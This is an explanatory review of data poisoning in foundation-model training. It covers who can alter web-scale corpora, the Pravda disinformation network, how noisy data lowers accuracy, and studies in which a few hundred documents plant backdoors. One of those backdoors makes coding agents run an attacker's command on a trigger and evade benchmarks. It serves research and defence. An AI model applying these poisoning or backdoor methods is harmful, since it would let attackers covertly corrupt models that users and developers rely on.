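# Security and accuracy when foundation models train on varied data that others can manipulate

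## What foundation models learn from, and who can change it

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing code or describing images. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on foundation models. Most of what these models learn comes from text and images that strangers put on the internet, and developers can review only a small fraction of it. Some of those strangers may add or alter data to change what a model learns, which researchers call data poisoning.

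Developers can filter the data, train only on sources they trust, or limit how much any one source can influence the model. All of these measures risk discarding honest data along with the bad, which may reduce accuracy. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argued that no large model can be both highly accurate and strongly secure. Whether they are right depends on what goes into a training set, who can change it, and how training turns it into a model.

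### How developers assemble a training set

Few leading developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents, source by source, the corpus used to train the institute's Olmo 3 models. The main part of the corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.87 billion documents. About three quarters of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

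| Source | Content | Tokens | Share | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | Anyone who runs a site or can post on one |
| Crawled PDFs | Academic documents | 805 billion | 13.6% | Anyone with a PDF on a site the crawler visits |
| Stack-Edu | Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| FineMath | Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% | As for Common Crawl |
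| arXiv | Scientific papers | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | Authors whose papers pass moderation |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Reference articles | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | Any editor, until another editor reverts the change |

The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, repetitive text and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact and near copies reduced that to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality within its topic, and the team dropped low scorers and repeated the best pages up to seven times. None of these steps checks whether a page is true or who wrote it. A planted page that reads like a clear explanation could therefore enter training several times, even though any identical copies posted online would first be reduced to one.

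Dolma 3 Mix has no separate collection of books, but other corpora do. In the English data for *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a small text-analysis model, public-domain books from Project Gutenberg rise from 0.2% of tokens in the first training stage to 6.7% in the third. The mix also depends on what data a company owns. For PaLM, a 2022 Google model, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a mix of 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia.

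User activity reaches Olmo 3 in less obvious ways. Quiz questions that another AI model wrote from Reddit threads make up 5.9% of a later training stage of 100 billion tokens. The quality classifier's examples of good text come partly from WildChat, a set of logged conversations between people and a chatbot. Those conversations therefore slightly influence which web pages the model is trained on.

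### Who can alter it

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could do so. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys a lapsed domain on the list controls what later users download from it. For 60 US dollars a year, the team could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images. Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers train on periodic copies of it, and a malicious edit that is live when a copy is made stays in that copy even if an editor quickly reverts it on the site. The team estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English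 articles this way, ignoring account bans and limits on editing.

The researchers did not poison any data themselves. They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none. Maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed. Checking them fully protects against this attack, but also discards images that changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had presumably changed for reasons such as resizing.

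Common Crawl is harder to protect because there is no trusted original to compare it with. It is also a larger target than Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 0.04% of Dolma 3 Mix. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. Of about 182,000 sampled pages, 3.4% had comment platforms. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filters modelled on Dolma 3's. Multiplying these three rates suggests that planted comments could get through on 0.13% of crawled pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool.

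That figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every page with a comment platform is open to the attacker and that the attacker posts on all of them. But an attacker who wants only 250 planted pages in the corpus would, by the same estimate, need to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters did little to separate planted comments from ordinary ones, 7.2% of which got through, a rate not significantly different from that for planted comments.

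### The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The best-documented attempt to plant text on the web for models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), released in March 2025 by the ratings company NewsGuard, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of answers.

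*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed this to "data voids", topics on which little reliable text exists. They criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own sample was small and collected on a single day.

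Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately picked topics without mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of answers. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can create a data void and then fill it.

A more serious problem is that all these audits tested chatbots that search the web while answering. A chatbot can quote a Pravda page it has just found without having learned anything from it in training. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election and found sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 4.0% of Latvian-language ones. They attributed the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve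 pages.

There is little evidence on whether models have learned from Pravda articles in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, counted 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Whether any model learned them is unknown, because the large open model that DFRLab could test, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has no training data from after December 2023, and the network wrote most of its articles later. DFRLab also tested the model on older Russian material. It completed an article from the state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. This doesn't prove that the model never trained on those pages, but it shows that a text's presence in a crawl doesn't guarantee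 that a model can reproduce it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, reports removing the Pravda network's domains from the training data.

Governments also shape the data without trying to influence models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used set of filtered web crawls. People must judge whether to count a state broadcaster as an honest contributor with a strong view or as a manipulative one, because no property of the text settles the question.

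### Training as averaging

Suppose n contributors supply data, each of which may be a person, a site or a machine. The model has d parameters, which are adjustable numbers that together form a vector θ. Training repeats four steps.

1. For each contributor i, compute a loss Lᵢ(θ), a number that grows as the model predicts that contributor's data worse. In a language model, the loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it.
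2. From each loss, compute the gradient gᵢ, which gives for each of the d parameters the direction and size of change that would fit contributor i better. (By convention the gradient points uphill, towards higher loss, so the update subtracts it.)
3. Average the gradients.
4. Move the parameters a small step η along the result:

θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

In practice, trainers draw random batches of documents and rarely know who wrote them. The batch average still estimates an average over contributors, but it gives more weight to those who produce more documents. The share of manipulative contributors, f out of n, can therefore differ greatly from the poison share ρ, the fraction of the data that is manipulated. For example, a couple of hundred manipulative websites are a negligible share of the web's contributors, but they can publish millions of articles.

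A plain average of gradients does not limit any one contributor's influence. If one of n contributors shifts their gradient by a vector v, the average shifts by v/n, so a large enough v can move it anywhere. But someone who supplies text cannot choose v freely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to a proof that poisoned data can do as much harm as freely chosen gradients, but its assumptions cover simple models such as linear and logistic regression and exclude foundation models.

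### Honest disagreement and small samples

Honest contributors would not all train the same model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, which some people would finish with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams. If six of ten honest contributors choose Federer and four choose Williams, a model with a single parameter that sets the probability p of "Federer" will settle at p = 0.6. At that point, the average gradient is zero but no individual gradient is, because the six each pull the parameter up by 0.4 and the four each pull it down by 0.6.

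Heterogeneity is how much honest contributors' data pull the model in different directions. For gradients, G measures it as the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average. In the tennis example, G is about 0.49. If two manipulators also write "Williams", the model settles at 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the manipulators' sentences are identical to those of the four sincere Williams fans. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base much of their impossibility claim on cases like this.

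Gradients also differ between contributors who share the same opinions, because each supplies a limited sample of text. A fan who writes "Federer" nine times in ten might do so eight times in one batch of ten sentences and ten times in the next. If a contributor supplies m examples, and random noise of size σ independently affects each of the model's d parameters, the gradient from those examples typically lies about σ√(d/m) away from the one that unlimited data would give. With a billion parameters and 10,000 examples, that distance is more than 300σ. Rare phrases increase this variation in language data because they occasionally produce very large gradients.

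Four times as much data per contributor halves this scatter but does not reduce the disagreement over tennis. In any single round of training, though, the trainer can't tell whether gradients lie far apart because of scatter, a sincere minority view or manipulation, so a rule that discounts distant gradients will act against all three.

### Accuracy, resistance and privacy

A developer wants clean accuracy, resistance to manipulation and privacy from training. Clean accuracy is performance on ordinary inputs, which researchers measure by benchmark score, loss or perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Resistance to manipulation means that when f of the n contributors supply whatever they like, the model stays close to the one the n − f honest contributors would have produced. The breakdown point is the share of manipulators at which no training rule can guarantee anything.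 Privacy means that nobody can work out from the model what a particular contributor supplied.

Attacks differ in which of these measurements they affect. An attack on general quality makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, so clean accuracy falls and a developer may notice. Other attackers want to change one specific behaviour and leave everything else normal. They may want the model to favour one company's products whenever the subject comes up, or they may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks.

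For privacy, researchers have a formal standard called differential privacy. Let A be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in that one of them lacks one unit of data. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set X of possible trained models,

P[A(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ X] + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The δ term is a small allowance for failure, which the following example ignores. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance when a person's data is absent. Including the data can raise that chance to at most 1.1% with ε = 0.1, 2.7% with ε = 1, and 20% with ε = 3. At ε = 14, a value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite from Apple's iOS 10, the bound is more than a million times the original chance, so it rules out almost nothing.

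In central privacy, a trusted trainer sees the raw data and, during training, adds the noise that provides the guarantee, while in local privacy each contributor adds the noise before sending anything.

A differential privacy guarantee also depends heavily on the unit it protects. If the unit is a single document and someone has repeated a secret in five of them, the simplest bound for that person becomes e^(5ε), which is over three million at ε = 3. Treating all of a contributor's documents as one unit avoids this problem, but it doesn't protect against what other people have written about that contributor.

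## How corrupted text lowers a model's general accuracy

Untargeted corruption, unlike a backdoor, makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It includes gibberish, garbled pages and text in the wrong language, whether an attacker or a faulty crawler added it.

To measure the damage, researchers train two models in the same way, one on clean text and one on text of which a share ρ is corrupted, and test both on clean text. The damage Δ is the relative rise in perplexity:

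Δ = (perplexity of the model trained on corrupted text) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A power law, Δ ≈ Cρ^a, is a convenient summary of how the damage to accuracy, Δ, depends on the poisoned share of the training text, ρ. The constant C sets the overall size of the damage, and the exponent a sets how quickly the damage shrinks as ρ falls. If a developer's filters remove nine tenths of the corrupted text, the damage falls a hundredfold when a = 2, tenfold when a = 1, and only about threefold (√10 ≈ 3.2) when a = 0.5. Even a very thorough filter therefore leaves much of the damage when a is small.

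### Random noise usually does little harm

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web text in which random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20% noise. For a model with a loss of 3, a 1% rise in loss raises perplexity by about 3%. If the increase in loss follows a power law in the share of noise, these figures imply an exponent of roughly 1.2, but two rounded numbers are too few to establish a power law. The gap between the models trained with and without noise narrowed when the team compared models that had done the same amount of training on clean text, so part of the increase in loss came from noise taking the place of useful text.

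The harm is small because gibberish doesn't look like language. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a string of random tokens almost never precedes an ordinary sentence, so the model can treat gibberish as a separate case and leave its other predictions nearly unchanged. Ru and colleagues prove a version of this. They assume that no opening string occurs in both clean text and noise, and that a slight improvement on noise makes the model worse on clean text by a much larger amount. Below a certain share of noise, the best model for the mixture is then also the best model for clean text alone. They suggest that multilingual models work for the same reason, since each language is close to noise for the others. The tennis example from the previous section violates the first assumption, because the manipulators' sentences begin exactly as the honest ones do.

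Some of the models trained on noisy data even did better than the one trained on clean data on text from arXiv and Wikipedia. The noise also did not clearly lower accuracy on four text-classification benchmarks, where simple classifiers built on the models' outputs averaged 71.2% with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. But a model can have lower loss and still be less accurate. When the 5% noise came from a narrow band of tokens, loss on clean text was lower than with evenly spread noise, yet accuracy fell to 69.8%.

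Toxic text in the training data can also make a model's toxicity easier to reduce later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of toxic text in the training data of one-billion-parameter Olmo models. More toxic text made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made their internal representation of toxicity more distinct, so the behaviour could be suppressed afterwards more easily and with less loss of general ability. The benefit depends on that later treatment. Toxic text is also still meaningful language, so the result doesn't extend to gibberish.

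### Noise can also make training fail

Corrupted text can also make a training run fail, and a smooth curve of damage against the share of poisoned data describes only runs that finish. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 random seeds for each setting, and counted how often the loss rose and stayed high. No run failed this way on clean text at any model size. With 5% noise, 15% of runs failed for a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters.

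Ru and colleagues had seen no such failures, and the type of noise explains much of the difference. They drew random tokens from the model's whole vocabulary, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that noise made of only a few distinct tokens caused far more failures. The choice of tokens hardly mattered. Adding noise or layers raised the failure rate, but widening the layers had little effect, so experiments on small, shallow models may understate the risk for large ones.

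The failures are easy to notice, and the team found that peak attention scores (the numbers that determine how strongly one token draws on another) can help diagnose them. These scores were lower in runs that failed because of noise than in runs that failed because the training steps were too large. The models lacked a known safeguard that normalises the inputs to those scores, so developers who use it may see fewer failures.

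### Why a smooth loss would give an exponent of 2

When training does succeed, the damage should grow with the square of the poison share. In the tennis example, a model trained only on honest contributors gives "Federer" a probability of p = 0.6. If a share ρ of all sentences are manipulated to end in "Williams", that probability falls to p = 0.6(1 − ρ). The loss on honest sentences then rises by about 0.75ρ². A poison share of 10% adds 0.0073 to the loss, and a share of 1% adds 0.000075, about a hundred times less.

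The same reasoning works for any number of parameters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the training loss on clean data, H the matrix that describes the curvature of that loss at θ₀ (its Hessian), and g the gradient of the loss on poisoned data at θ₀.

1. Mixing in a small share ρ of poison moves the minimum by about −ρH⁻¹g, a distance proportional to ρ.
2. At θ₀ the clean loss is at its lowest, so its slope is zero and a small move costs nothing to first order.
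3. What remains is the curvature term, ½ρ² · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the curvature of the loss on clean test data.

The result is a theorem that assumes the loss varies smoothly with ρ, the clean minimum is not flat in any direction, and the clean model sits at the minimum of the test loss. A model that stops training early, or learns from a limited sample, generally misses that minimum. A small amount of corruption then changes its test loss in proportion to ρ, so a = 1. This change can also lower the loss, which is one way a little noise might improve a model. An exponent that is not a whole number, however, requires the loss to vary less smoothly.

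### What the fitted exponents look like

In 2026, researchers tested this on language models built like the Olmo series, with 135 million, 388 million, 490 million, 774 million and 1.29 billion parameters. They trained each on between 8.7 and 39.9 billion tokens of web text. For every model trained on poisoned text, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, number of tokens and schedule.

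The researchers used two kinds of corrupted text, both made up of chat exchanges with a fixed marker in the user's message. The reply was random bytes in one kind and a French translation of an English document in the other. The researchers set the share of poisoned data by token count and measured the damage only on clean text.

For both kinds, a power law with a non-integer exponent fitted the damage well. The exponent began near 1 early in training, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. The larger models also followed their power law more steadily down to small shares of poisoned data. This is encouraging for developers of large models, since a higher exponent means that filtering removes damage faster.

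The models differed in amount of training as well as size. The smallest was trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on 21 and the largest on 31. Since the exponent changes during training, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the difference in training. All five models are also very small by current standards.

### A model in which rare examples carry the signal

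The same researchers proposed that non-integer exponents arise because much of what a model needs to learn sits in rare, extreme examples. A trainer who limits the influence of these examples also limits the harm that poisoned data can do, but loses some of what the model needs to learn.

They made this precise in a form of linear regression they could solve exactly. Each training example gives information about one of the model's parameters and has a random size U. The chance that U exceeds t is t^(−q), so very large examples are more common when q is smaller. The trainer scales down anything above a cut-off τ. The poisoned examples carry wrong answers as large as the cut-off allows, up to a constant factor, so raising τ makes each of them more harmful. The trainer then picks the τ that gives the least total damage, and that choice depends on the amount of data per parameter.

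When data is so scarce that each parameter gets only a few examples, most parameters get no poisoned ones. A fraction proportional to ρ do, and a single poisoned example can shift such a parameter by about τ, for a squared error of τ². Leaving out constants, the damage is τ^(−q) from lost signal plus ρτ² from poison. The best cut-off τ is proportional to ρ^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the damage proportional to ρ^a with a = q/(q+2).

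If each parameter gets many examples, the clean ones dilute the poison in every parameter. With a cut-off of τ, poison causes a shift of only ρτ and lost signal causes a shift of τ^(−(q−1)). The damage is the square of the sum of these shifts. It is smallest when τ is proportional to ρ^(−1/q), which makes the damage proportional to ρ^a, with a = 2 − 2/q.

| Tail exponent q | a with scarce data | Effect of a tenfold cut in poison | a with ample data | Effect of a tenfold cut in poison |
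|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | Damage falls 2.7-fold | 0.67 | Damage falls 4.6-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 1 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 0.67 | 4.6-fold | 1.5 | 32-fold |
| Very large | 1 | 10-fold | 2 | 100-fold |

The exponent returns to 2 only when extreme examples are very rare and data is ample. For q above about 1.24, the exponent is smaller when data is scarce, which makes the model more fragile. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4.

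The exponents are well established within this model, but they are hard to apply in practice for two reasons. First, the best cut-off depends on ρ, which a real trainer doesn't know. Second, the comparison is with a clean model that has no cut-off, so the damage here also includes the signal that the cut-off discards. In the language-model experiments, both models had the same training, so this loss of signal largely cancels out.

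### From regression to language models

The proposed link to language models depends on training time, not on gradient clipping, the cap developers put on the size of training updates. Near the end of training, a model's loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. In a direction with curvature λ, training for a time T moves the model a fraction 1 − e^(−λT) of the way to its best value. The model gets close to that value early in sharply curved directions but moves little in nearly flat ones, so stopping at time T works like a cut-off that excludes the flattest directions.

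This argument holds only if very flat directions are common. The researchers checked this on one model with 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens. The share of directions with curvature below λ shrank only roughly as λ^0.3 as λ decreased, so many directions were nearly flat.

The rest is hypothesis. The researchers assume that the unlearned part of the clean signal shrinks as T^(−r) while the influence of poison grows as T^s, with r larger than s. Balancing the two gives a = 2r/(r + s). The measured value of 0.3, combined with the simplest assumptions about the unmeasured quantities, gives r = 0.65 and s = 0.5, so a is about 1.13.

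The weak point of this theory is the role of training time. At any fixed training length, the theory gives the damage as a term proportional to ρ plus a term proportional to ρ². A true fractional exponent appears only if training gets longer as the poison share gets smaller, but the experiments compared different poison shares at the same training length. The researchers reconcile the two by assuming that their training length happened to be close to the point where the terms balance. However, if both terms are positive, their sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over a limited range, even without a heavy tail. The sum can't look like a power law with an exponent below 1, so the falling exponents of the smaller models remain poorly explained. The fits therefore support the finding that damage is often not quadratic more strongly than they support the theory's explanation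 for it.

### Other laws, and what changes the damage

A rival description treats corruption as a loss of data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extend a standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

Here Q = 1 − ρ is the quality of the data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. In experiments with translation and language models trained at seven levels of quality, the loss changed predictably. For small ρ, the formula predicts that the damage is proportional to ρ, so a = 1, and that it shrinks with more data.

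The damage from corrupted data depends on the type of corruption. Subramanyam and colleagues cite a classical result that when examples are sorted into two classes and a random fraction η of the labels is wrong, D examples are worth only D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. The data keeps 64% of its value when 10% of the labels are wrong, and none when 50% are. Wrong labels do far more damage than Ru's gibberish because they contradict correctly labeled examples.

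A single quality score may also be too simple. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* reports on more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 23 versions of a dataset that differed in how the text was deduplicated, filtered or rewritten. These choices changed both the constants and the exponents of the fitted scaling laws, whereas the formula of Subramanyam and colleagues keeps its exponents fixed regardless of quality. The best dataset also depended on the scale of training, so a ranking of datasets from small models may not hold for large ones.

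Training methods also affect how much corrupted text harms a model. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models a short warm-up on artificial sequences before training them on web text in which random tokens had replaced some passages. The sequences came from a thousand small neural networks with random weights, so they looked like noise but had a pattern to learn. For a one-billion-parameter model, 65 million tokens of warm-up lowered the final loss by 0.10 to 0.15. With 15% noise, the warmed-up model matched one trained without the warm-up while using 49% less web text.

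In the smaller models that the team tested most fully, the warm-up helped even with clean text and helped more as the noise increased. A warm-up on purely random tokens did almost nothing. During later training, the warmed-up models gradually learned to stop using corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. The same corrupted text can therefore lower two models' accuracy by different amounts, so the share of poisoned text alone doesn't determine the damage.

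Most of these experiments used poison shares of 1% or more, which an outsider would struggle to reach. For example, 5% of Dolma 3 Mix is almost 300 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues estimated that planted comments could appear on at most 0.13% of crawled pages, and most of the text on those pages would not come from the attacker. If an attacker made 0.1% of the tokens random noise, extrapolating from Ru's 0.2% rise in loss at 5% noise gives a rise of 0.004% with a = 1 and about 0.03% with a = 0.5. For a model with a loss of 3, even the larger rise is about 0.001, which is as much as Guo and colleagues saw between clean runs that differed only in their random seed. This extrapolation relies on one small model, and the exponent could change at such low shares. Still, an attacker with so little text has much more to gain from changing one specific behaviour than from making the model slightly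 worse at everything.

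## Behaviours planted by a small number of documents

A benchmark score is an average over test questions. If a planted behaviour affects a share π of those questions and leaves the model otherwise unchanged, the score can move by at most π. For a backdoor, π is zero unless the trigger appears in the test. For a false belief about one vaccine, π is the share of questions whose answers depend on that belief, which may be a fraction of a percent on a general test. An attacker who wants one specific behaviour could therefore plant it while barely reducing clean accuracy, provided that training leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged.

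### Gibberish on cue, from 250 documents

Researchers used to express an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted several behaviours by poisoning 0.1% of the data. One of them, a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, still worked after alignment training when only 0.001% was poisoned. A fixed percentage becomes harder to supply as datasets grow. For example, 0.1% of Dolma 3 Mix is almost six billion tokens. But models of every size in that paper trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether success depended on the share of poisoned documents or on their number.

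Souly and colleagues separated the two in October 2025. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They used three random seeds for every combination, training 72 models in total.

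The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant visibly garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, both learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents.

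A second set of experiments used a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German. The team resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the share and whether they started from an early, middle or late checkpoint. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one.

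The backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on all eight benchmarks. It scored slightly higher on four and the same or slightly lower on the other four.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training undoes

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Across the same range of dataset sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language-switching behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo to succeed more than 80% of the time.

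The team fitted formulas to these results in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By these formulas, a hundredfold increase in clean data adds only three to five examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so these summarise the tested range but are a poor guide beyond it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

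Benchmarks were an even worse guide to poisoning here than in pretraining. On 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the original Llama model scored 95%. Fine-tuning without poison lowered the score to 50%, while fine-tuning with poison lowered it only to 75%, so a developer comparing the two fine-tuned models on this test would have preferred the one with the backdoor. Scores fell partly because the fine-tuned models had difficulty answering with the letter of the option they chose.

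Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but the speed varies widely. In Pythia, the attack's success declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero.

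Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour worked faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't deliberately write such examples, so this result is weak evidence of how well ordinary alignment training would work. Souly and colleagues accordingly do not claim that their pretraining attacks would survive realistic alignment training.

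### A harmful action that survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested survival directly, and with a more dangerous behaviour. The models were agents that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking string that could occur in the user's own request.

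The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through three stages of training on clean data: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. After each stage, the researchers tested the model 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests containing the trigger. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the model ran the attacker's command at least once, averaged over three seeds, for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

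| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
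| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor rarely works after pretraining because the model has not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning on clean data teaches the model that format, so the backdoor begins to work more often. Later training stages change its success rate little. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

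Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, although an attacker may get many chances across many users. On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every request carried the same 1.8% risk, roughly 40% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The observed figure is 10.5%, so the rare trigger works fairly often on a few requests and almost never on the rest. Results also varied a lot between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

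Accuracy on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. At the end of training, the poisoned models chose the right command for 67.2% of ordinary command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the reference answer exactly on 11.5% of tasks, and the clean model did so on 11.9%. Without the trigger, the fully trained agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

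### False medical claims without a trigger

Misinformation, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger, so any user who asks about the subject may encounter it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still performed as well as clean ones on the open benchmarks that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models.

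In an experiment quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion tokens. It came from 2,000 generated articles that cost the researchers five US dollars, and it raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%. That effect is small compared with a backdoor that works almost every time, and it took six times the share of poisoned data needed to backdoor Souly's largest model. But a slight bias in medical answers affects everyone who asks, not only people whose input contains a trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also found that, without a trigger, poisoning lastingly biased the model towards the attacker's preferred answer when users asked it to compare two products or factual claims.

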